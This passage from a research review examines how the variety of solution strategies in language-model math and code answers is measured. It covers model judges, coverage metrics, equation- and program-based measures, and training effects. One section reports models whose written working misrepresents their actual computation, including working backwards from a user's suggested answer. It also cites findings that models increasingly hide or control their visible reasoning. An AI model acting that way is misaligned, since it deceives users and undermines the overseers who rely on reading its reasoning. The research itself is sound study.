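In the repeated runs on 20 problems, Gemini's cumulative total rose from 35 of the 55 human strategies to 37 and then to 39. The four models' separate totals, including strategies not on the human list, add up to 144 after one run, 167 after two and 177 after three. The summed total grew more slowly in the third run, but both figures were still rising, so 39 is a lower limit on how many of the 55 Gemini could produce.

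None of these counts shows which method a model uses when nobody asks for variety. Research on students similarly separates the methods they know from the one they use first. *Turning Potential Flexibility Into Flexible Performance* gives students credit for potential flexibility on a problem if they know both the standard method and an innovative one and recognise the innovative one as better. They get credit for practical flexibility only if they use the innovative method on their first attempt. A student can therefore score 12 out of 12 for potential flexibility and zero for practical flexibility.

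Measuring a model's default behaviour requires many answers to an ordinary prompt, but Yang and colleagues collected only one answer per problem from each model with their single-solution prompt. For their tests of response sets, Lee and colleagues used an ordinary prompt to sample 32 solutions from each of three models on 469 problems, or about 45,000 solutions before removing the incorrect ones. That is far too many for 17 volunteers to compare, so Lee and colleagues used a language model to sort them.

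## Language models as judges of strategy

A model judge can sort far more solutions by method than people can. Lee and colleagues paid about $7 per model to have GPT-5.2 group up to 64 correct solutions to each of 150 problems, or up to 9,600 solutions. Their 17 volunteers gave 160 judgements. But the number of strategies a judge finds depends on the choice of judge and the wording of the question it is asked, as well as on the solutions.

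### Three ways to ask

The simplest format is a yes-or-no question about two solutions. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* collected solutions from eight models, asked Llama-3.3-70B whether pairs of them used different strategies, and trained a smaller model to imitate its answers. A solution's diversity is the share of the other solutions that the smaller model classifies as different from it. In a set of four where only two match, the matching solutions score 2/3 each and the others score 1.

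The number of pairs grows quickly, from 28 for eight solutions to 2,016 for 64. A second format avoids comparing every pair by giving the judge many solutions at once and asking it to group them.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, group a model's eight attempts at a problem in three stages. First, a larger model from the same family states its criteria and explains in prose which solutions belong together. A second prompt extracts the groups from this text, and a third converts them to a list with one group number per solution, such as [1, 3, 2, 2, 1]. The last two stages make the result readable by a program, but they can introduce clerical errors. If the first stage omits a solution or puts it in two groups, the third cannot produce a correct list.

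*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) also groups all the answers to a prompt in one call to a language model, then uses the labels to score smaller sets of answers. A set's diversity is the number of groups it contains divided by its size. Eight answers can form 70 sets of four, so reusing the labels replaces 70 calls with one. The groups include wrong answers, so a failed attempt at an unusual method can raise a set's diversity score.

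Lee and colleagues have the judge group only correct solutions, in batches of at most eight. The judge then groups one representative from each of these groups, and the other solutions move with their representative. This takes nine calls for 64 solutions. However, the second pass can only merge groups, so if the judge wrongly puts two methods together in a batch, they stay together.

In the third format, the judge rates the diversity of a whole set, as in the five-point ratings that Chen and colleagues collected for sets of ten responses. A rating takes one call but doesn't show which solutions the judge considered alike, so nobody can check it against human labels for pairs. A score of 4 could mean four related methods or two very different ones.

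### What the instructions count

Hu and colleagues tell their judge to treat solutions as different only when their overarching strategies are "completely distinct", not when they differ only in sub-steps. The prompt in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* is much less strict, since it also counts differences in crucial intermediate steps. Orney and colleagues use examples to steer their judge towards both high-level and low-level differences in reasoning.

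Lee and colleagues found in early trials that a judge given a simple prompt split solutions too finely. It separated solutions that used the same idea if one had different notation or an extra check of the answer. The final prompt lists such differences as ones to ignore and tells the judge to merge groups when in doubt. If one sentence can explain why two solutions work, they usually belong in the same group.

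One of the problems they grouped shows how much these instructions matter. The task is to find the length of CD, which bisects angle C in a triangle with sides AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15. Qwen3-8B-Base reached the correct answer, 4√10, in six of 32 attempts. All six solutions use the angle bisector theorem to find that D divides AB into lengths of 5 and 4. Four then apply a formula for the length of a bisector, one applies Stewart's theorem and one applies the law of cosines.

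A judge following Hu and colleagues' instructions could reasonably put all six solutions in one group, because each divides AB in the same way and then applies a standard result. A judge that takes crucial intermediate steps into account could find three strategies. The triangle has a right angle at B, so the shortest method is to use Pythagoras' theorem, which gives CD² = 12² + 4² = 160. None of the six solutions does this, although four mention that the triangle is right-angled.

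Orney and colleagues apply a still broader definition in a task where the model has to find any pair of numbers that satisfies an equation such as y = x² + 3x + 7. Two correct answers count as different strategies if they use different values of x, such as 1 and 2, even though the model substitutes a number into the same formula both times.

### The same answers with different scores

If a model solves x² − 5x + 6 = 0 eight times, one judge might sort the solutions only into algebraic and graphical, while another might treat every method as a separate strategy.

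| Method | Solutions | Coarse group | Fine group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring | 3 | Algebra | 1 |
| Quadratic formula | 2 | Algebra | 2 |
| Completing the square | 1 | Algebra | 3 |
| Plotting the curve and finding where it crosses the axis | 1 | Graphs | 4 |
| Plotting y = x² and y = 5x − 6 and finding where they meet | 1 | Graphs | 5 |

The coarse judge finds groups of 6 and 2, which have an entropy of 0.56 nats and an effective number of about 1.75 strategies. The fine judge finds groups of 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, which have an entropy of 1.49 nats and an effective number of about 4.46. The effective number more than doubles even though both judges grouped the same answers from the same model.

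Other judges could give a number in between. Hu and colleagues use this same equation to explain their idea of a strategy, and treat factoring and the quadratic formula as different strategies. A judge that separated the three algebraic methods but counted the two graphs as one strategy would give an effective number of 3.75.

The choice can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose model A factors the equation six times and plots the curve twice, while model B factors it three times, uses the formula three times and completes the square twice. The coarse judge scores A at 1.75 and B at 1, while the fine judge scores A at 1.75 and B at 2.95. No conversion factor can correct for this, so scores from different prompts are not comparable.

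### Pairwise verdicts that do not form groups

Pairwise verdicts can contradict one another even when each is reasonable. Suppose one solution to the cube problem multiplies polynomials, a second splits the towers by the colour of the missing cube, and a third subtracts the unwanted colourings. A judge could match the first with the second because the polynomial product contains the same three cases, and the second with the third because both work by cases. It could still easily call the first and third different.

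No grouping fits all three verdicts. A program counts one strategy if it joins any solutions linked by a "same" verdict, and two if it requires every pair within a group to match. With two groups, the second solution could go with either of the others. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* avoids this choice by averaging the pairwise verdicts in its diversity score. Here the average shows that a third of the pairs differ, but not how many strategies there are.

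The judge's mistakes add to the problem. If each verdict had an independent 89% chance of being right, all 28 pairwise verdicts on a set of eight solutions would be right less than 4% of the time. When a program groups solutions through chains of matches, one false match can merge two large groups.

Asking the judge to sort the whole set always produces consistent groups, but it's still ambiguous where the second cube solution belongs. The judge may group it differently if the solutions appear in another order.

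### Comparing equal numbers of correct solutions

Lee and colleagues summarise the groups with cov@N, the expected number of distinct strategies among N correct solutions. Suppose a model has M correct solutions to a problem, and the judge sorts them into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on. The estimate is

cov@N = Σᵢ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, N) / C(M, N)],

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N solutions from M. The fraction is the share of those choices that miss group i entirely, so each term is the chance of including the group at least once. The researchers average the result over problems.

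In the quadratic example, four of the eight solutions can be chosen in 70 ways. Under the coarse grouping, every choice includes some algebra, since there are only two graphs, and 15 choices include no graph. Cov@4 is therefore 1 + (1 − 15/70) = 1.79. An even split between algebra and graphs would give 1.97, because a sample would rarely miss either one. The fine grouping gives 3.21, so cov@N, like the effective number, depends on the judge's standard.

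N has to be the same for every model. Suppose two models both use one strategy in 70% of their correct solutions and each of three others in 10%. If the first model gets 4 of 16 attempts right and the second gets all 16 right, the expected number of distinct strategies is 2.0 for the first and 3.4 for the second. The second model looks more flexible only because it has more correct solutions.

This affects some published comparisons. Hu and colleagues measure cover@n, which, despite its similar name, is the share of known human methods that appear in a model's correct solutions from n attempts. They sampled 32 attempts at each of 20 competition problems and matched the correct ones to human methods by hand. Their trained model covered more methods than the original on four problems and the same number on the other 16. They compared all of each model's correct solutions, however many there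 were, so some of the gain could come from higher accuracy.

Orney and colleagues track the number of strategy groups among the correct answers to each training prompt, and this count has the same problem. It rose steadily under their method, but it could have risen just because more of the eight answers per prompt were correct. The count is also a less independent check because the judge that produced it supplied the training reward.

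Matching the number of correct solutions does not remove every difference. The judge needs more batches to group 60 correct solutions from one model than 16 from another, and it might group the larger collection more finely or more coarsely. "Correct" also refers only to the final answer. Two of the six triangle solutions put the right angle at the wrong corner, though this does not affect the result.

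### Why pass@k is not a substitute

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* uses pass@k to measure diversity in mathematics, on the grounds that more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. But a model can reach a high pass@k with a single method. If that method works in 20% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 16 is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. A model that always succeeds has a pass@k of 100% whether it uses one method or ten.

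Lee and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct written plans for different approaches and compared sets of attempts with the same expected accuracy per attempt. The model solved 67.2% of problems with four attempts at one plan, 71.9% with one attempt at each of four plans, and 75.3% with eight attempts at one plan. Varying the plan therefore helped, but less than doubling the number of attempts. A rise in pass@k is weak evidence of new strategies unless accuracy per attempt stays the same.

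### Choosing problems with several methods

Lee and colleagues filtered MATH for problems with at least three workable approaches, which left 2,469. They used 2,000 for training and 469 for evaluation.

On 50 problems with human labels, the filter's GPT-5.2 judge had a precision of 96% and a recall of 87%, so it let few unsuitable problems through but missed about one in eight suitable ones. When Claude Sonnet 5 both proposed and judged the approaches, precision was 87% and recall 80%.

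The filter uses different rules from the later grouping. In the filter, the judge is instructed to count only one approach if a problem reduces to a single standard equation, such as a quadratic. The equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 would therefore fail the filter, even though the table lists five methods for solving it. For more complex problems, the filter counts different viewpoints on the same calculation as different approaches, whereas the grouping instructions favour merging. A problem can therefore pass the filter with three approaches but get a lower count in the grouping, even if a model uses all three.

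Selecting such problems makes differences between models easier to see, but it also raises the average count, so a cov@16 of 2.3 on these problems does not mean that a model typically uses two methods on ordinary mathematics.

To compare trained models, Lee and colleagues narrowed the set again, to 150 problems for which every version of Qwen2.5-3B, including the base model, had at least 16 correct solutions in 64 attempts. This makes the samples comparable but leaves out problems the base model rarely solves. cov@16 would therefore not count any new methods that training taught the model for those problems.

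### Agreement with human labels

GPT-5.2 agreed with the human labels that Lee and colleagues collected on 68 of 80 pairs (85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 91%). The researchers had developed the prompt on separate problems, so they did not tune it to these pairs.

The judge's 85% measures agreement with the final label, whereas the annotators' 80%, which the paper describes as comparable, measures agreement with each other. When two annotators disagreed, one of them necessarily matched the final label. On average, an annotator therefore matched it in the 64 cases where the two agreed and in half of the 16 where they disagreed, which is 72 of 80 cases, or 90%. By this measure, the judge did slightly worse than a typical annotator, although the comparison favours the annotators because their own answers determined most of the final labels.

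The judge made 10 of its 12 errors on the 16 pairs where the two annotators disagreed, and only 2 on the 64 pairs where they agreed. It matched the researchers' decision on 6 of the disputed pairs. Guessing would match about 8, so there is no sign that the judge can settle borderline cases as the researchers would.

Claude Sonnet 5 also matched 85% of the final labels, with 7 errors on the clear pairs and 5 on the disputed ones. The two judges disagreed with people about different pairs.

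These tests also cover only part of the procedure. People labelled pairs of solutions, but the judge has to sort up to 64 solutions in batches. A direct test would compare the judge's groups with groups people made from the same solutions.

The evidence for the classifier in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* is weaker. It was 89% accurate on 200 held-out pairs of mathematical solutions, but Llama-3.3-70B supplied the reference labels, so the figure measures agreement with Llama rather than with people. If Llama agreed with people 85% of the time and the classifier's errors were unrelated to Llama's, the classifier would agree with people about 77% of the time.

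For everyday prompts, the researchers did have human labels, and a classifier trained on them agreed with people on 78% of 100 held-out pairs, more than GPT-4o or o1-mini did with a written prompt. A small model trained on human judgements can therefore be a better judge than a more capable model given only instructions, at least for deciding whether two everyday answers say the same thing.

### Changing the judge

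Lee and colleagues repeated their comparison of trained models with Claude as the judge. The table gives cov@16 for five versions of Qwen2.5-3B: the base model, one trained only for correctness with GRPO, and three trained with an added reward for some kind of variety.

| Version | GPT-5.2 as judge | Claude Sonnet 5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.30 | 2.13 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Reward for varied embeddings | 1.85 | 1.77 |
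| Reward for varied wording | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| Reward for varied equations | 1.88 | 1.71 |

Both judges found fewer strategies in every trained version than in the base model, but the size of the drop differed. For GRPO, it was 22% with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 16% with Claude. The judges also ranked the four trained versions differently. The version trained with a reward for varied equations scored highest with GPT-5.2 and lowest with Claude.

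The ranking may not have meant much to begin with. Across three training runs of each version with different random seeds, the GPT-5.2 scores had standard deviations of about 0.09 to 0.14, and Claude's four scores for the trained versions differ by at most 0.08. The evidence supports the claim that strategy coverage fell after training on these problems, but it doesn't support a ranking of the training methods.

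*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) examined judges more broadly. Most of its tests asked which of two answers was better, so the error rates do not transfer directly to judging whether two solutions share a strategy. No judge was the most accurate on all four datasets, and larger judges were not reliably more accurate. Moving from the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to the 32-billion version raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, but on another dataset accuracy went from 78% to 77%.

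When the researchers swapped the two answers, the smallest Qwen3 model also changed 32% of its verdicts, and MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, changed 14.7%. The same check is easy to apply to strategy, because the order of two solutions doesn't affect whether they share a method. For a judge that groups solutions in batches, the order also determines which solutions it sees together. Researchers can shuffle the solutions, group them again and report how much the number of groups changes.

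The software around a judge can also affect results. In an experiment where two judges debated their verdicts, the program counted any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for the first answer. It did not save the replies or record how often this happened, so Yang, Hou and Yang could not tell how much of the change in accuracy came from the debate. A pipeline that converts prose into groups therefore needs to record failed conversions.

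Asking the same judge several times does little to improve its accuracy. A majority vote of five replies from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy on the misleading comparisons only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the replies tended to be wrong on the same questions. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent. Voting can remove occasional errors, but not those that come from a standard all the votes share. For example, a judge that always treats Stewart's theorem and the law of cosines as separate strategies will do so in all five votes.

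## Equations, programs and reasoning traces as evidence of method

Annotators and model judges read whole solutions, so wording can influence their decisions. Structural measures remove the prose and compare the equations, the list of steps or the program.

### Arithmetic steps

Troshin and colleagues' measure, computation flow, uses a language model to rewrite each solution as a list of arithmetic steps in a standard form. For example, "Janet sells 9 eggs at $2 each, which gives 18" becomes 9 × 2 = 18. The score is the number of different steps in the response set divided by the total number of steps.

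Suppose Janet has 16 eggs, eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. One solution computes 16 − 3 = 13, 13 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. Another computes 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. Five of the six equations are distinct, so the pair scores 83%. Two paraphrases of the first solution would score 50%, because they would share all three equations. The measure correctly ignores paraphrase, but it counts a rearranged subtraction as a largely new method.

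Comparing extracted equations can also miss a real difference in method. Suppose the problem is to count the handshakes when five people all shake hands with one another. One argument is that each person shakes four hands, which gives 5 × 4 = 20, but this counts every handshake twice, so the answer is 20 ÷ 2 = 10. Another argument has the people arrive one at a time and shake hands with everyone already there, which gives 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4. Writing this sum backwards beneath itself produces five columns that each add up to 4, so twice the sum is 5 × 4 = 20, and the answer is 20 ÷ 2 = 10. If the extraction keeps only the multiplication and the division, the two arguments look identical.

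Troshin and colleagues acknowledge that the score merges identical steps from different parts of a solution, though they found that this rarely happens. They suggest numbering repeated steps, but this would not distinguish the handshake arguments, which use the same steps in the same order.

Removing the prose and comparing only the arithmetic changes the results. When Troshin and colleagues sampled answers independently, Qwen3-4B-Thinking had more varied wording than Qwen3-4B-Instruct (47.9% distinct word sequences against 33.1%) but less varied arithmetic (30.7% distinct steps against 47.7%).

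Like distinct-n, the score tends to fall as the number of solutions grows. This favours the procedure that asks a model to list several solutions in a single reply, because it produced only 2.3 to 3.9 usable solutions on average, while the study's other procedures produced more than four. Wrong answers can also raise the score. In the researchers' illustration, the only response with different arithmetic gets the problem wrong.

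### Distinct equations

*Progress or Regress?* (2024) introduced a similar measure for algebra, the share of unique equations among all the equations in a set of solutions. The researchers sampled 50 answers per problem from a 7-billion-parameter model over several rounds of training on its own output. The share fell among both correct and incorrect answers, as did the diversity of phrases and embeddings. Because all these measures fell together, the experiment does not show whether the equation measure detects anything the text measures miss.

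A program that compares equations needs a rule for when two of them are the same. If it compares them character by character, (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 and (x − 3)(x − 2) = 0 count as different. Algebra software could recognise them as equivalent, but it would also treat both as equivalent to x² − 5x + 6 = 0, which would erase the factoring step. In a correct algebraic solution, each line is often equivalent to the one before it, so merging all equivalent equations removes much of the evidence of method.

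Other versions of the measure make different errors:

- *DIVE* (2025) counts distinct sequences of equations and treats each sequence as a separate reasoning path. If a solution to the egg problem ends by checking that 9 + 7 = 16, it becomes a new path.
- *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) computes the share of a correct solution's formulas that appear in no other correct solution. If four solutions use one method and four use another, with the same formulas within each group, every solution scores zero. Eight copies of a single method would get the same score.

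Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested whether equation diversity tracks a model's "potential" on 500 competition problems. They defined potential as the share of problems a model solved within 16 attempts, out of those it had failed on a single try at temperature zero. They tested 12 models. Among those that got more than 40% right on the single try, equation diversity explained 81% of the variation in potential (R² = 0.81). There was no clear relationship among weaker models.

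This does not establish that more methods lead to more solved problems, because the researchers counted equations from all 16 responses, including wrong ones. A model that makes varied calculation errors will produce more distinct equations than one that repeats the same mistake, and it may also reach the right answer more often, even if it always uses the same method.

### Matching steps between solutions

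Reasoning Path Divergence compares descriptions of steps instead of equations. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, have a language model summarise each solution in three to five steps. The instructions ask for the method without the specific numbers, such as "Combine the individual rates to find the total work rate." An encoder turns each summary into an embedding. If the shorter list has steps a₁, …, aₘ and the longer has steps b₁, b₂ and so on, the distance is

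RPD = (1/m) Σᵢ minⱼ [1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)].

The score is the average distance between each step in the shorter list and its closest match in the longer one. The order of the steps does not affect the score, and a more detailed write-up of the same argument stays close to the original.

Extra steps in the longer solution do not affect the distance. If a four-step solution contains all three steps of another solution and adds a decisive new idea, the distance between them is zero. A new idea in the shorter of two solutions increases the distance.

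In one of the researchers' examples, the task is to find the constant term of

(x² + 2x + 1)(x² − 3x − 2) + (x² + 4x + 3)(x² − 2x − 1).

One solution expands everything, while the other multiplies only the constants, which gives 1 × (−2) + 3 × (−1) = −5. The distance between embeddings of the full texts was 0.015, slightly below the middle of the range for pairs of solutions in the sample, but the step-based distance was 0.259, higher than for 87% of pairs.

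The other example is less convincing. The task is to find the largest a for which ax = x³ + 1 has a real solution. One solution expresses a as a function of x and sets its derivative to zero, while the other finds where the line y = ax is tangent to the curve y = x³ + 1. Ju and colleagues call these fundamentally different strategies, but both use a derivative to reach 2x³ = 1 and a ≈ 1.89. The problem is also faulty, because a cubic equation always has at least one real solution. There is therefore no largest a, and 1.89 is only the value above which there are three solutions instead of one. The researchers had no reference answers for their problems and checked only that the solutions were complete, so some of the strategies they compared may lead to wrong answers.

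In a test of the measure, several methods each picked the most different pair of solutions to each of 100 problems. A model judge then decided whether the two solutions in each pair used different strategies.

| Method of picking the pair | Pairs judged different |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 27% |
| Embeddings of full solutions | 40% |
| A language model reading all the summaries | 44% |
| Embeddings of whole summaries | 48% |
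| Reasoning Path Divergence | 53% |

Summarising the solutions seems to help. Matching individual steps adds only five percentage points over embedding the whole summary, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 problems.

These percentages also depend on what the judge counts as different. In a separate check of the 1,600 problems from which the sample was drawn, the same judge model found only one strategy among all the solutions to 58% of the problems. Only 42% therefore had a pair with different strategies, yet Reasoning Path Divergence succeeded on 53% of the sample. Sampling may explain part of the gap, but the prompts also differed. The check counted only differences that change the whole path of a solution, whereas the judge compared pairs for differences within a shared overall strategy.

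Lee, Kim and colleagues likewise found that distinct equations and a step-by-step comparison had trouble telling two approaches from three.

### Solution divergence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Solution Divergence and Its Effect on Large Language Model Problem Solving*, combine the pairwise distances between responses into a single score for the set. They use edit distance for maze paths, which are strings of moves, and embedding distance for mathematics and code, so the measure still compares whole texts in those two domains.

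The calculation treats the solutions as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar ones. The main score for M solutions is M minus the average eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian, a matrix built from the strengths of the links. This is simpler than it looks. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which here are each solution's total similarity to the others, so the score reduces to

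divergence = 1 + (M − 1) × mean pairwise distance.

The score runs from 1, when all M solutions are identical, to M, when they are all completely different, but it doesn't count methods. For example, ten solutions might be split evenly between two methods, with a distance of 0 between solutions that use the same method and 1 between solutions that don't. Then 25 of the 45 pairs have different methods, so the score is 1 + 9 × 25/45 = 6, although there are only two methods.

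Li, Yang and colleagues compared a range of models' divergence scores on 50 problems with their success on another 50. They did this for each of three tasks, with both one and ten attempts, and found a positive relationship in five of the six cases. The procedure may explain part of this relationship. Every model needed the same number of correct solutions per problem, and when a model had too few, the researchers added copies of the ones it had. Copies have a distance of zero from their originals, so models that solved fewer problems would tend to get lower divergence scores even if their correct solutions used equally varied methods.

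### Grouping programs by algorithm

Programs are easier to compare than mathematical prose because their structure is explicit and researchers can run them. In *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?* (Lee, Chon and colleagues, 2025), a language model explains the logic of two correct programs and decides whether they use the same algorithm. The researchers pick a program at random, group it with every remaining program that the model considers similar, and repeat until none are left. They then compute the effective number of algorithms and the expected number among K programs, with the same formula as cov@N.

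On introductory problems from the programming competition site AtCoder, 25 correct programs used about three different algorithms when people wrote them and about two when a model did. More accurate models did not write more varied programs. GPT-4o solved 94% of the problems within ten attempts, and its effective number of algorithms was 1.22. A base model with 6.7 billion parameters solved 67%, but its effective number was 1.65, closer to the 2.08 for people.

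The judge made some clear mistakes. One problem was to count the three-digit passwords with digits from 1 to N. A program can compute N³ or generate every password and count them. The judge correctly separated the formula from a program that looped through the passwords, but grouped the formula with another program that generated them using a library function. In a survey on 60 pairs, people accepted the judge's reasoning 91% of the time when the two programs had similar text and 72% when the text was very different. People also agreed only weakly with each other when the texts differed most (kappa 0.25). Some consider depth-first and breadth-first search the same algorithm because both visit every point in a network, while others separate them because they visit the points in a different order.

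*Beyond pass@k* (2026) groups programs with a plagiarism detector instead of a judge. One task was to decide whether any of the given numbers add up to a target. The detector's groups included programs that store the reachable sums in a set, programs that mark them in a table, and programs that search recursively. The set and the table hold the same information, so a stricter reader might count the first two groups as one algorithm.

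In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) label such differences at three levels: the general paradigm, the technique and the data structure. For problems with two contrasting human solutions, they checked whether ten programs by Gemma-4-31B included a match for each. Where the human solutions differed in paradigm, the programs matched both on 28% of problems with an ordinary prompt and on 61% when the model was repeatedly asked for something new. Ten programs by other people matched both on 70%. Where only the data structure differed, the figures were 10%, 23% and 80%. The gap between the model and people therefore depends heavily on how fine the measured differences are.

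The same study applied the Vendi score to 24 models and 1,000 problems, using an encoder trained on model judges' verdicts about pairs of programs. The human solutions scored 14.27 and the most diverse model 4.84. With equal numbers of solutions, the best prompting method reached 70.5% of the human score. These results agree in direction with those of Lee, Chon and colleagues, but 14.27 is too high to be a plausible count of algorithms among the roughly 25 human solutions to a typical problem. The encoder agreed only moderately with a panel of six judge models, and it may be sensitive to differences in authors' coding habits, which would raise the human score more than a single model's.

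### Running the programs

Comparing programs by their outputs removes differences in coding style, but it also hides differences in algorithm. For example, insertion sort and bubble sort both turn 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3. *Functional Entropy* (2026) groups programs that behave the same from the outside, which helps predict correctness because wrong programs tend to fail in different ways. But when a task has only one right output for each input, all correct programs fall into the same group, whatever algorithm they use.

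In *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Zhang and Lu (2026) present BehaveSim, which compares two programs by the sequences of intermediate solutions they produce, such as partly sorted lists. It aligns the two sequences, allowing one to move faster than the other, and converts the total distance between matched entries into a similarity. The final score is an average over many inputs.

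They tested it on four kinds of program pairs. The table gives average similarities, where 1 means identical.

| Kind of pair | Example | Syntax | Embedding (Qwen3) | Outputs | BehaveSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar code, different process, same result | Matrix multiplication with the loops in another order | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Similar code, different process and result | A route that always goes to the nearest city, or always to the farthest | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
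| Different code, same process and result | Depth-first search written with recursion or with a loop | 0.76 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Different code and process, same result | Quicksort and bubble sort | 0.57 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

In Zhang and Lu's examples, syntax-based and embedding-based measures both score two versions of one algorithm as less similar than two different algorithms with nearly the same code. BehaveSim ranks these pairs correctly, but Zhang and Lu chose them to illustrate the problem it solves.

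The result can depend on how often the program's progress is recorded. Starting from 3, 2, 1, insertion sort reaches 2, 3, 1 after its first pass and bubble sort reaches 2, 1, 3. If insertion sort moves items by swapping neighbours and every swap is recorded, both algorithms go through 2, 3, 1 and then 2, 1, 3, so their records are identical for this input. The records differ for longer lists such as 4, 3, 2, 1. The measure also doesn't work for a program that just computes N³, because such a program has no intermediate solutions.

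### Does the text show the method the model used?

All the measures for mathematics assume that the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a clear exception. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and traced the computation inside the network. They found two parallel routes, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together the routes produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

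The model gave that explanation after it had answered. Written working, by contrast, can contribute to the answer, but it can also mislead. In another test, the researchers asked for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down, and mentioned that they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which leads to 4. The trace indicated that it had found 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested answer. When the problem contained √0.64 instead of the cosine, the model wrote 0.8 because it had computed the root. In both cases, the written working looks like an ordinary calculation from left to right.

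These case studies cover one model, and the tracing method uses a simplified copy of the network that does not capture all of its computation. They show that what a model writes can differ from what it computes, but not how often this happens in long solutions.

The problem may be more common in newer models. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI Systems Are Becoming Harder to Monitor* (December 2026) that leading models can solve more hard problems with no visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What Affects Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Across the Model Lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

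Both findings complicate comparisons between models. A stronger model might calculate that Janet has nine eggs left without showing that step, and write only 9 × 2 = 18. Its computation flow would then look less varied than a weaker model's, even if it reached the nine in different ways. And if a model can control its visible reasoning, asking it for a new method may change what it writes more than the computation behind it.

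A strategy label therefore describes the text. If a model adds 36 and 59 by the same internal routes in ten runs, but explains five of the answers by carrying and five by rounding 59 up to 60, the effective number of strategies is two even though the model used only one computation. In the cosine and square root examples, one label would cover two computations. Strategy entropy can therefore be higher or lower than the diversity of the computations inside the model.

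### Why the written method still matters

For many purposes, the written method matters more than how the model came up with it. A student who reads both solutions to the cube problem learns two ways to count the towers. A reader can check each argument separately, and a mistake in one may not affect the other.

Programs are a stronger example, because a program's algorithm determines what happens when it runs. If a model writes both quicksort and bubble sort, the quicksort program will usually be much faster on long lists, whatever happened inside the model. A developer choosing among samples can compare their speed, memory use and ease of maintenance. Jangra and Muresan also mention fault tolerance, where engineers run several versions of a program so that a bug in one does not make the whole system fail. Using different algorithms can help, but the versions may still fail together if they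 are all based on the same misreading of the task.

Text labels are much weaker evidence about the model itself. If a method disappears from a model's solutions after training, prompting the model to use that method can show whether it can still write a correct solution that way. Finding out whether the model's computation has changed, however, requires looking inside the network.

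## What training experiments show about wording and strategy

Measuring a model before and after RLVR can show whether it has lost strategies or only ways of wording them. The comparison is hard to interpret because training also makes the model more accurate, and a model that makes fewer mistakes tends to give fewer different answers. Most experiments so far have trained open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to the much larger leading models.

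### Trees of equivalent steps

*BODHI* (Saha, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that offers every model the same choices. The researchers collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 AIME problems from four strong reasoning models. They used one language model to split the solutions into steps and another, GPT-oss-120b, to label which steps were mathematically equivalent. A program then merged the solutions to each problem into a tree, where solutions share a path from the root until their steps are no longer equivalent. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the equivalence labels against the complete solutions and found five errors.

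A fork marks a different next step, which is not always a different strategy. In the cube problem, one solution might start by counting the towers that leave out a red cube, and another by counting those that leave out a blue cube. These steps are not equivalent, so the tree would fork, even though both solutions split the problem by the colour of the cube left out.

### Two wordings against two steps

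At each fork, the researchers give a model the solution so far and two possible continuations. The score S of a continuation is the average log-probability of its tokens. The two scores are converted into a two-way choice,

P₁ = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)), with P₂ = 1 − P₁,

and the candidate preference entropy is

CPE = −P₁ log P₁ − P₂ log P₂.

It is 0.69 nats when the model rates both continuations equally and falls as the model comes to prefer one of them.

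Saha and colleagues computed this for two kinds of pair at 2,500 forks. A wording pair consists of two continuations from the same branch that express equivalent steps in different words, while a method pair consists of continuations from different branches. If RLVR only standardised a model's style, entropy would fall for the wording pairs and stay the same for the method pairs.

The experiments compare RLVR-trained models with distilled models, which learn from solutions written by a stronger model. For Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, RLVR started from the distilled version, so the difference between the two versions comes from RLVR. For Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen2.5-32B, distillation and RLVR were applied separately to the same base model, so the difference could come from either method. None of the four comparisons shows how far RLVR moved a model from its base model.

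In all four families, the RLVR model had significantly lower entropy on method pairs than the distilled model. It also had significantly lower entropy on wording pairs in every family except Qwen3.5-9B. The drop was larger for method pairs in three of the four families. For Qwen3-8B, the difference between the two drops was not significant (p = 0.11), so at most one of the two direct before-and-after comparisons clearly shows a larger effect on method than on wording. The evidence is stronger for the simpler claim that RLVR does more than standardise style.

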